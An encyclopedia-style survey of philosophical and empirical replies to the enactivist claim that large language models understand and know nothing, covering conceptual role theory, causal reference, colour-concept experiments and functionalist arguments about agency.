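# Critics of the enactivist view that large language models lack understanding

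## What the enactivists deny, and its place in the wider debate

Enactivism is the view, in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that cognition is something a living organism does in dealing with its surroundings according to its own needs. On this account, even a bacterium that swims towards sugar does a little of this, because the sugar affects whether it survives. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions or complete tasks. Several enactivists have concluded that an LLM understands nothing, because it has no metabolism and no needs of its own.

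The enactivists' critics often start from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes its owner wince and pull away, a definition that doesn't require nerves. Functionalism removes one reason for ruling out in advance that LLMs understand, but it does not show that they understand anything. Other critics argue from theories of meaning, or from experiments on what networks learn. Several of the best-known replies are older than the clearest statement of the enactivist position, and their writers had other opponents in mind, so it matters exactly what that statement denies.

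### The letter of 2024

In a two-page letter to *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson state the enactivist view in reply to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul. Yildirim and Paul had proposed that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge", shown by their reliable success at generating the next word, and perhaps some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Evan Thompson is one of the founders of enactivism. The three object that Yildirim and Paul treat LLMs as agents when they are only models, and expect causal understanding to come out of mere prediction.

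Goddu and colleagues compare LLMs to maps and abacuses. On their view, a map does not know the way home and an abacus does not know arithmetic, but neither is ignorant, because tools are not the sort of thing that could know. Tools have no purposes of their own, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make them and use them for human purposes.

The letter compares LLMs to an abacus, but an abacus does nothing until someone moves the beads, whereas an LLM can write a new answer to a question nobody has asked before. Readers who think this difference matters will want a reason for classing the two together. The three give one only in the letter's last lines, where they say that LLMs are not agents. They cite a 2022 paper by Andrea Roli and colleagues on how organisms come to know the world, and add little argument of their own.

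They have more to offer on prediction. If coloured light falls on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red, anyone can soon predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. Psychologists normally reserve the term "instrumental knowledge" for this second kind of knowledge, or more exactly for action-outcome learning, such as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Such learning supports causal intervention, which means changing one thing to see what else changes.

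The letter cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose notation makes the difference precise. P(red | yellow), the chance of red given that yellow has just appeared, is high, but P(red | do(yellow)), the chance of red after somebody shines a yellow torch at the wall, is no higher than it was before. Watching the wall is not, in general, enough to determine the second probability.

Goddu and colleagues go further, holding that no quantity of observations could give a predictor the idea of making something happen. Their evidence comes from developmental psychology, where research suggests that children get the idea of a cause from their own goal-directed actions and those of other people. But this research describes how humans acquire the concept and does not show that there is no other way to acquire it. Much of the critics' case depends on that distinction. Other people's actions are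 also among the sources the research identifies, and the text that LLMs learn from is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next. Goddu and colleagues do not consider whether reading about actions could substitute for seeing them.

Yildirim and Paul had admitted that crediting LLMs with causal abstractions of the world takes "a leap of faith". The letter counts three leaps, all into absurdity. One is to think that a model could become the thing it models. In the letter's view, LLMs carry out our tasks, and their answers are true and relevant only by our standards; ChatGPT is "a pretend subject engineered by real subjects". Another is to think that statistics over tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM handles, could yield causal knowledge. The three add that the links between tokens may well reflect the truth about physics or arithmetic, but that this would still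 not justify attributing knowledge of either to the system. This matters a good deal for the experiments on world models, because an accurate picture of some domain inside a network would not, on its own, change their minds.

The last leap the three object to is treating LLMs as agents at all. After writing that LLMs perform our tasks and not their own, they correct themselves, saying that LLMs "do not really do anything at all" and so cannot know anything. This argument assumes that only agents can know things. If that is true and LLMs are not agents, the conclusion follows without the traffic light example. Readers who reject the assumption are left with the argument about causal learning, which experiments might help to test.

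### Reference, sensation and life

People who say that LLMs lack understanding because they lack a body can mean at least three things, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

They may mean that an LLM's words do not refer, that nothing ties them to things in the world. The best-known argument for this is the octopus test, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on land exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals and starts sending messages of its own. In Guerzhoy's retelling, in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), the octopus might fool the humans for a while, but a sufficiently complicated query would expose it, because it has never had access to what the signals are about. The octopus stands for the LLM, which has had access only to the form of language.

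*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts this argument under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others. The argument holds if meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside language, because a system whose only contact with the world is through language cannot learn that relation. The argument also depends on what data the octopus receives. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) changes the story so that the cable also carries images, audio and sensor readings from the humans' world. Getting enough data might then be a practical difficulty for the octopus, but there would perhaps be no difficulty in principle, and on that reading of their paper, Bender and Koller agree.

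A different complaint is that LLMs have never felt anything. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the word "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies. An LLM can use the word, but according to this complaint, understanding it means connecting it to a sensation rather than to more words. Cameras would not obviously help, because a system could learn to identify tickling in any video without ever having felt a tickle.

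Enactivists also object that an LLM has no life or agency of its own, and no needs that its actions serve. Adding sensors would not answer this objection, and even a robot body might not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this question separately from the question of reference. It discusses LLM-based "agents", programs that store goals, break them into sub-goals and act on them, and asks whether the word fits systems with no intrinsic goals or motivations. It concludes that this largely depends on how thick a notion of agency one has. These programs qualify under a thin notion, on which an agent is something that pursues goals through actions, but the enactivist notion is among the thickest.

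Goddu and colleagues rest their case on this last complaint and on causal learning. They argue that a knower must act, and learn from acting, in pursuit of things it needs or wants. They do not use Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment or take sensation as a premise. They come closest to the point about reference with the phrase "empty tokens", which they do not defend. A critic who shows that an LLM's words refer, or that a camera would make them refer, has therefore answered Bender and Koller but not the letter's argument.

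Other writers sympathetic to enactivism give up the octopus argument. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, reject the sharp split between form and meaning that the argument needs. They ask how LLMs can recombine form into text with new and relevant meaning if computation deals only in form. Their answer is that much of meaning lies in the patterns of how people use language, and that LLMs model those patterns, including clichés and biases, but only as far as writing records them. They even grant that LLMs often seem to know, in a pragmatic sense, which facts are relevant in a situation, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought a formal system could not do. They still don't credit LLMs with understanding, because they think the patterns in human language explain the fluency better than any likeness between the machine and a mind. Birhane and McGann (2024),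 in *Large Models of What?*, argue that there is no such thing as a complete language for an LLM to model. They see language as something people do together, with their bodies and at some risk to themselves, whereas an LLM has nothing at stake. So a critic who proves that LLMs capture a great deal of meaning is proving something that some of these enactivists already accept.

### Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate

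The dispute over the letter is part of a larger debate, which Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute surveyed two years before the letter appeared. They found two camps. One held that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level, and some of its members accused the doubters of "AI denialism". The other replied that systems which learn only to predict words pick up the form of language but not its meaning, and that anyone who sees understanding in them has fallen for the Eliza effect. This is the tendency to read a mind into any machine that talks, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled people. One member of this camp thought that intelligence and agency were "the wrong categories" and that LLMs were more like libraries or encyclopedias, a comparison close to those with the map and the abacus.

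Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the split with a 2022 poll that asked researchers in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. They report that 51% of 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which presents the poll, counts 480 completed responses but reports results only for the 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the preceding three years. The 51% presumably describes that smaller group, which included about one in twenty of those eligible and heavily over-represented Americans.

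The poll closed in June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. Its wording also mixes the three complaints. A researcher who thought no tool could ever know anything would have disagreed with the statement, and so would one who thought the model only needed a camera. Michael and colleagues also asked about models with access to images and sensor data, but neither question separates the enactivist's reason for disagreeing from the other two.

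Test scores had not settled the matter either, and Mitchell and Krakauer explain why using the language model BERT. One benchmark gave BERT a short argument, such as that a person who stole a car at 17 should keep the right to vote, and asked whether it fitted better with the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT came close to human performance. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove those cues, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. Succeeding through an accidental correlation in the data is called shortcut learning. BERT was a small, early model, so we can't conclude anything about later models from its failure. Mitchell and Krakauer argued more broadly that at the scale of LLMs, any such test might contain correlations too subtle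 for people to spot. If that worry applies to every test, no score can rule it out, which is a reason to look inside the network as well as at its answers.

They closed with three questions. Is talk of understanding in LLMs a category error, because these systems are not and never will be the kind of thing that can understand? Or do LLMs create something like the concept-based mental models central to human understanding, even without physical experience? If not, could their enormous systems of statistical correlations still produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding?

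The letter belongs under the question about category error, because saying that a map is not even ignorant means that it is the wrong kind of thing to be called ignorant. The replies belong under the other two questions. Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that meaning comes from the relations between concepts, and the experimenters who look for world models inside networks both hold that the right sort of internal structure can form without a body, which bears on the question about concepts. Yildirim and Paul's instrumental knowledge, which rests on reliable success, is closer to the question about functional equivalence. Mitchell and Krakauer listed these questions before the letter existed, so this sorting is an interpretation, and it fits imperfectly. They take human concepts to be causal models, so the letter's argument that prediction cannot yield the idea of a cause is also a negative answer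 to their question about concepts, the question on which the enactivists and their critics come closest to meeting.

### How the question stands in 2026

Mitchell has since grown warier of the word "understanding". In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast episode from July 2026, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asks Mitchell what would count as evidence that an AI system understands. Mitchell doubts that there is "any sort of single notion of real understanding", and mentions a philosopher who had sorted it into 25 types. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then answer questions about it poorly, so it understands along one dimension and not another. Deep understanding may just be understanding along many dimensions. Mitchell is hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

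This does not put Mitchell on the critics' side. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell sounds rather like the enactivists, saying that humans are embodied, seek information actively and care about the consequences of what they do, while an LLM has no body and no desires of its own. But Mitchell draws a milder conclusion, that any world models LLMs may have "are not like ours".

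In *Machine understanding*, a review also published in 2026, Chen, Grimm and colleagues argue that anyone who asks whether a system understands should first specify the system, the target and the kind of understanding. They illustrate the different kinds with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. On an ability-based account, which identifies understanding with performance, LOOK-UP can seem to understand more until someone asks about a time that is not in its table. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands more because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. One can add to either account a requirement that the ability or model arose through the right causal contact with its target, or a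 requirement about subjective experience.

Bender and Koller's complaint fits the requirement about history, and the tickle fits the one about experience, but the enactivist complaint does not clearly fit any of the requirements. Chen and colleagues discuss embodiment under history, as one way for a system to get the right contact with the world, alongside access to external tools and feedback from human trainers. Enactivists, however, do not regard a living body as a means of contact that a search engine could replace. Chen and colleagues also treat the idea that AI systems are tools as a reason to favour ability-based accounts, since people mostly want performance from a tool, whereas Goddu and colleagues treat it as the reason AI systems are not the kind of thing that can understand or fail to understand.

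## The argument that meaning comes from relations between concepts

One influential reply to Bender and Koller denies that words have to refer to things in order to mean something. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rely on conceptual role theory, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Their paper is short and does not number its steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

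1. Reference does not determine meaning. Many words mean something without picking out any object, and people understand other words without knowing everything those words apply to.
2. What gives a concept its meaning is mainly its role among other concepts.
3. Whether a system has meanings therefore depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and nobody can read this off its architecture, training data or objective.
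4. Text contains evidence about how human concepts relate, because people used those concepts to write it.
5. LLMs have learned many of these relations, judging by their performance and their internal geometry.
6. LLMs therefore probably have some important parts of meaning, though not all of it.

### Accordions, stamps and forces

Piantadosi and Hill begin with words that have no obvious referent, such as "justice" and "wit". People also understand phrases for things that don't exist, such as "aphid-sized accordion", or can't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine". The philosopher Gottlob Frege gave the example of "the morning star" and "the evening star". Both phrases refer to Venus, but people once thought they referred to two different objects, so the meaning of each phrase must include more than the planet itself.

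These cases show only that there is more to meaning than reference, and the argument needs a stronger conclusion than that. A defender of reference could reply that "aphid" and "accordion" each refer to something, and that the odd phrase gets its meaning from those two words.

Postage stamps are real and familiar, but none of their physical features seems essential. Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered everything it could apply to, but people know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, people knew straight away that they could use them to buy stamps.

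The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of *f = m · a*, force equals mass times acceleration. The equation doesn't quite define any of its three terms, but it relates them to each other. Most people who use it could say very little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

If meaning depends this much on relations between concepts, facts about how engineers built a system cannot show that it lacks meanings, because those facts may reveal little about how its internal states came to relate to one another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the similar mistake of inferring that LLMs only predict tokens from the fact that developers trained them to do so. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a network that DeepMind trained to predict the shapes of single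 proteins. AlphaFold was given no zinc ions in training, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Likewise, a huge training set does not prove that an LLM has meanings.

### How text could be enough

Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text to learning about gravity from the moon's movements. An astronomer can work backwards from the movements to gravity because gravity produced them, and human concepts likewise produced the text.

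They add an analogy from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its position and its velocity. If someone records only the position, *x(t)*, a single reading doesn't determine the velocity, but the pair *(x(t), x(t − τ))*, the position now and the position a short time τ ago, is enough to work out both. Plotted over time, these pairs trace a loop with the same basic shape as the loop traced by the full state. In 1980 Packard and colleagues showed that the geometry of much more complicated systems can sometimes be recovered from a one-dimensional record. In this analogy, text is a limited record of how people use their concepts.

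The mathematics covers systems that follow fixed laws, and it is not obvious that people writing on the web do. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that a learner could plausibly recover some properties of meaning this way, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones. Even when the method works perfectly, it recovers the pattern of a system's behavior but not what kind of system produced it. An electrical circuit that oscillated in the same way as the pendulum would leave the same record.

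They also concede that reference can be part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. They accept that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better, and they write that experience of agency, and of a perceptual environment like ours, "may lead to the richest, most human-like understanding". They think such experience would enrich meanings the models already have, much as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water.

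### Testing the claim on colours and bodies

Experiments can test whether LLMs have learned how human concepts relate. Colour is a good test case because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues located 18 common English colour words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They got the locations from a dataset in which 51 people had named 330 colour chips. They then gave three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, template sentences such as "the skirt is red" and extracted each colour word's internal vector (a list of numbers). If the models had learned how colours relate, words for similar colours should have had similar vectors.

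The researchers measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on the template sentences and ELECTRA's scored 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means the two rankings agree on about 62% of comparisons. The match was weak, but it wasn't due to chance, because it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23.

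The researchers also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colour space, and subtracted the variance that a similar map explained when the colours were shuffled. BERT scored 0.76 on this measure and ELECTRA 0.78, though simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. These results support the claim that text carries information about how colours relate, but give less reason to think the larger models are special.

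Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, set a harder task. They showed GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. They did the same with compass directions and words such as "left", using small grids of digits. GPT-3 might have memorised the colour codes from web pages, so they also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a wrong code but kept the relations between colours. In a third condition they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for concepts missing from the examples.

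| | True world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 |

The scores were low even though the marking was generous, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". But rotation made almost no difference, whereas random assignment cut the scores by half or more. Pavlick concludes, in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024), that GPT-3 lacks the percepts but that "the conceptual structure's there". However, GPT-3 did about as well when "red" went with the wrong colour, so the relations it had learned gave it little help in identifying the right colours.

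These models are very old by the standards of 2026, and their scores don't show what current models can do. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human and LLM concepts more broadly and found a weaker match on sensory and motor features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see the study as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements.

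Studies of this kind usually give an LLM the instructions written for human participants and ask it to rate, on a scale such as 0 to 5, how strongly a word is connected with a sense or a part of the body. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a recent study by Wu and colleagues found that the models' ratings improve substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. The models improved without getting a body, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they needed from text and only had to learn to use the scale, or perhaps because the human ratings supplied information about bodies that ordinary text leaves out.

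*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that if grounded and ungrounded representations do not measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. If they do differ, researchers should use human data to decide which is the better model of the mind. By that standard, the result from Xu and colleagues is evidence that grounding matters for the sensory and motor side of concepts. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since on their view an LLM could have a less complete concept of kicking than of justice and still have both concepts.

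### Whether relations are enough

Ohm's law, *V = I · R*, has the same form as *f = m · a*. A system that knew only that one quantity is the product of two others could not tell which law it had learned. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that real concepts have far more relations than this. They hold that having the right relations lets a person work out what a word refers to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that relations between representations can give meaning to very few words. The exceptions are words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. They build on a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more Chinese. LLMs use vectors where older AI systems used symbols, but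 relating vectors to other vectors seems no better at solving this problem.

Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some LLMs do refer. In their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it while dealing with the world. The function comes from selection, just as the heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts persisted. When developers train an LLM on human preferences for factually accurate answers, they select internal states that help it get facts right. Those states can then perform their function well or badly, which allows for error as well as truth. One could object that raters reward what they believe, so the selected function might be to please raters. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue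 that training on prediction alone could select such states in limited domains, and cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games.

This account conflicts with Piantadosi and Hill's on the importance of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an LLM whose randomly initialised parameters happen to be identical to those of a trained model. They hold that its states would represent nothing, because they have no training history. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, the two models should have the same or nearly the same meanings, because their internal relations are identical.

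Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has suitable intentions, which LLMs lack. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would call Sita's statement false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only her intention can explain why.

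They test conceptual role theory on the word "and", where the theory looks strongest. According to the theory, a speaker means *and* by a word if the speaker is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". But an electrical AND gate has the same structure, and its 1s and 0s can stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim. The structure amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B already express something that could be true or false.

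Their case that LLMs lack intentions is weaker. They allow intentions to be implicit, which roughly means that a speaker's concepts explain what the speaker says. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, but they argue that an LLM encodes "bat" as the same vector for both. This is true only of the initial vector. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer then adjusts a word's vector to fit its context. If the adjusted vectors distinguish the animal from the cricket bat and affect what the LLM writes next, they look quite like implicit intentions.

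Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that this reply does not answer. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as ours. An LLM trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. It is hard to believe that people talking about different things would write the same sentences, but if this is even possible, relations between words cannot determine which language an LLM is using.

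### Reference through causal history

The two communities' words would still have different histories, and many philosophers think a word's history fixes its reference. On the causal theory associated with Saul Kripke, parents name a baby, others pick up the name, and later speakers refer to that person because they belong to this chain, however little they know about the person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to LLMs in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false, but it is still about Peano. LLMs also get their words from people who used those words to refer.

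Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether LLMs can have such an intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that they don't need one, because the intention matters for keeping later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and an LLM's design does the same. Engineers build LLMs to apply words just as they are applied in the training texts.

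Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that LLMs use words in "just the same way" as people, because they learn from statistics and cannot see a beach ball in front of them and call it red. Green prefers a simpler argument, that an LLM's sentences have their ordinary meanings because the LLM performs what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Similarly, Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and the sentence still means that the dog barks.

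The Swahili example also shows that this kind of meaning falls far short of understanding. Green leaves open whether LLMs understand language, Koch assumes that they have no mental states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on understanding. The causal theory may supply the reference that Bender and Koller found missing, but a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Conceptual role is one candidate for what such a speaker lacks, so the two replies to Bender and Koller may work better together.

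In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could in principle think. If he is right, the lack of senses does not by itself rule out thought in an LLM, though this doesn't show that any LLM thinks.

### Where this leaves the enactivists

Conceptual role theory is more compatible with embodiment than its use here suggests. Millière and Buckner point out that in Block's original version, concepts had to mediate between sensory inputs and behaviour, and LLMs have neither in any straightforward sense. Robots can have both, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a system called SayCan, an LLM breaks instructions into steps for a robot but does not learn from the results of the robot's actions, so the body adds nothing to what the LLM's states represent.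 Goddu and colleagues could agree about SayCan, but training a robot on the results of its actions might not satisfy them either, since it need not give the robot purposes of its own.

Piantadosi and Hill's argument is a strong reply to Bender and Koller, who assumed rather than showed that meaning requires reference. It does not address the premise in Goddu and colleagues' letter that only agents can know things. Piantadosi and Hill's list of what LLMs lack includes the ability to simulate situations in which their behaviour affects their surroundings, which is close to the action-outcome learning that Goddu and colleagues require. But Piantadosi and Hill treat this as a gap in an LLM's concepts that better models might fill, whereas Goddu and colleagues treat learning by acting as the source of the idea of a cause.

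## Functionalist replies about knowledge and agency

In *From task structures to world models*, the proposal that prompted the letter, Yildirim and Paul (2023) distinguished two kinds of knowledge and asked how much of the human kind a machine trained on text could have. They did not claim that LLMs know things in the way people do.

They call the human kind of knowledge "worldly knowledge." Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball grasps this fact using a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces. They define a world model as a causal abstraction that preserves the structure of what it represents, as the physics engine in a video game does for falling objects.

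Instrumental knowledge is knowledge that a system has because of its abilities. For an LLM, the important ability is inferring the task from a prompt and predicting words accordingly. On the web, a summary often follows "TL;DR", so a network predicts the next words better if it infers that a summary is due. Yildirim and Paul think this knowledge goes beyond the rules and patterns of a language, but may involve very little knowledge of the world. Translation software, for example, improved mainly through better statistics.

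Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which was easier to balance on the other, a ball or a box. It answered correctly every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. A model of how round and flat-sided things behave should not depend on which words name them. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, based on its training text, which works well for common phrases and badly for rare ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a correct answer from a newer system wouldn't show whether it had a better model of physics or better statistics about text.

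Yildirim and Paul suggest that predicting words could produce a world model through compression. A network has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress it, and one efficient way to compress many descriptions of rolling and falling objects is to recover the few variables that govern the motion. They admit there are many other ways to compress a dataset. They concluded from Othello-GPT that getting from prediction to world models was "a realistic outcome", but they expected LLMs trained on ordinary language to gain only partial worldly knowledge.

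One reason is that more detailed simulations take more computation. Predicting whether spilled water will run left or right takes a much coarser simulation than predicting its exact path, and training would favour only as much detail as the common tasks justify. People make a similar trade-off, representing what their current goals require and ignoring the rest. In an LLM, though, the tasks that appear often in training determine which details it represents. Goddu and colleagues could fairly point out that these tasks belong to other people.

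### How much of the dispute is about a word

Yildirim and Paul answered the letter later in 2024 with a two-page response subtitled *new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge*. The subtitle matches their original article, in which they wrote that AI had created "a different kind of knowledge".

Paul took the idea further in *Instrumental knowledge in animals and machines*, an article for the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Instrumental knowledge now has three conditions: truth, "instrumental belief" and justification. These conditions resemble the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, with instrumental belief in place of ordinary belief.

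The ball-and-box example shows why the belief condition matters. Under the 2023 definition, GPT-4 would count as knowing which is easier to balance, because it gave the right answer without a hint. But if believing something means being disposed to rely on it however the question is worded, GPT-4 hardly believed its answer. And if a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, as many philosophers hold, the effect of rewording also counts against justification. A stricter definition of instrumental knowledge would therefore exclude some correct answers.

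Paul also excludes thermostats. The 2023 definition already suggests a reason, since it requires success at tasks across a wide range of domains and a thermostat has only one task. The same requirement would exclude the map and the abacus.

Paul concedes that LLMs do not perceive, seem to have no world models, and lack action-outcome learning as psychologists define it. Given these concessions, the complaint that "instrumental knowledge" already means something else in psychology is purely about terminology, and a new name would remove it. The dispute over "knowledge" is also partly about terminology. Both sides can agree that LLMs often give true answers and that people learn from them. That doesn't show that LLMs know anything, because people also learn the temperature from thermometers.

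Even if both sides agreed on terms, they would still disagree about whether prediction alone could yield causal understanding and whether only agents can know anything. Yildirim and Paul treated the first as an open question for experiments.

### Being a tool and being only a tool

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism", the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" next-token predictors or machines without saying which capacity they lack. By the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproduction. The comparison is meant to show that a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

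Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than any collection of text, and competition for resources may have favoured cognition in ways that predicting text does not. But they also note that developers now often train LLMs to do more than predict.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) find the same fallacy in the remark that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton. The bill is linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this. If "everything" includes understanding a question, the sceptic has conceded that LLMs understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't.

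This criticism only partly applies to the letter. Goddu and colleagues do say that LLMs lack agency and don't learn from their own actions, and Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt substantive theoretical arguments from their attack. The comparison with maps and abacuses is more vulnerable, because a guide dog can know the way to the shops even though people bred and trained it for human purposes. Enactivists would answer that the dog also has a life of its own. That answer is consistent, but then the lack of a life is what excludes LLMs, and calling them tools adds nothing to the argument.

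### Cappelen and Dever on the missing body

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and then rely on links between mental capacities. For instance, answering a question normally involves understanding it and knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it. They insist that they are not functionalists. They treat what ChatGPT does as evidence that it has a mind, but don't claim that having a mind consists in doing such things.

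Cappelen and Dever describe most objections as moves in a "game of lacks", in which a sceptic names something that LLMs lack and says that cognition requires it. A defender can deny that LLMs lack it or that cognition requires it. Cappelen and Dever also consider the reverse argument that if understanding requires some feature, and ChatGPT plainly understands questions, then ChatGPT must have that feature. An enactivist will argue instead that ChatGPT lacks the feature and therefore does not understand. The choice between these arguments depends on whether a reader is more certain that ChatGPT understands questions or that understanding requires the feature. Goddu and colleagues dispute that ChatGPT understands questions when they call it a pretend subject.

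Cappelen and Dever set aside an uncharitable reading of the embodiment requirement and distinguish two others. On the first, the problem is that an LLM cannot properly update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world, and on the second, it is that the LLM has no causal connection to the world. Both complaints have become easier to answer since developers connected LLMs to search engines and other software. A system that runs a program and reads the error message receives new evidence and can change its answer accordingly, although its weights usually stay the same. The program's behaviour also causes what the system writes next, which is a fairly direct causal connection.

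The enactivist complaint, which neither reading captures, is closer to one that Cappelen and Dever discuss separately under the heading of wellbeing: that nothing is better or worse for ChatGPT. A reader could accept that an LLM updates its beliefs and is causally connected to the world and still think that nothing matters to it.

### Representation and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, and ask whether LLMs meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. On one family of theories, an internal state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Other theories require the state to help cause the system's behaviour, to take part in recognisable reasoning, to share the structure of what it represents, or to come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein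 argue that LLMs meet all five conditions, with training as the process of selection. They concentrate on theories that explain representation in physical terms, and say it is hard to judge LLMs by theories that base it on conscious experience.

This would not persuade Goddu and colleagues, who allow that the links between tokens may reflect the truth about a domain. But Goldstein and Levinstein agree with the enactivists that representation is not enough for a mind with beliefs and desires. They say that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act.

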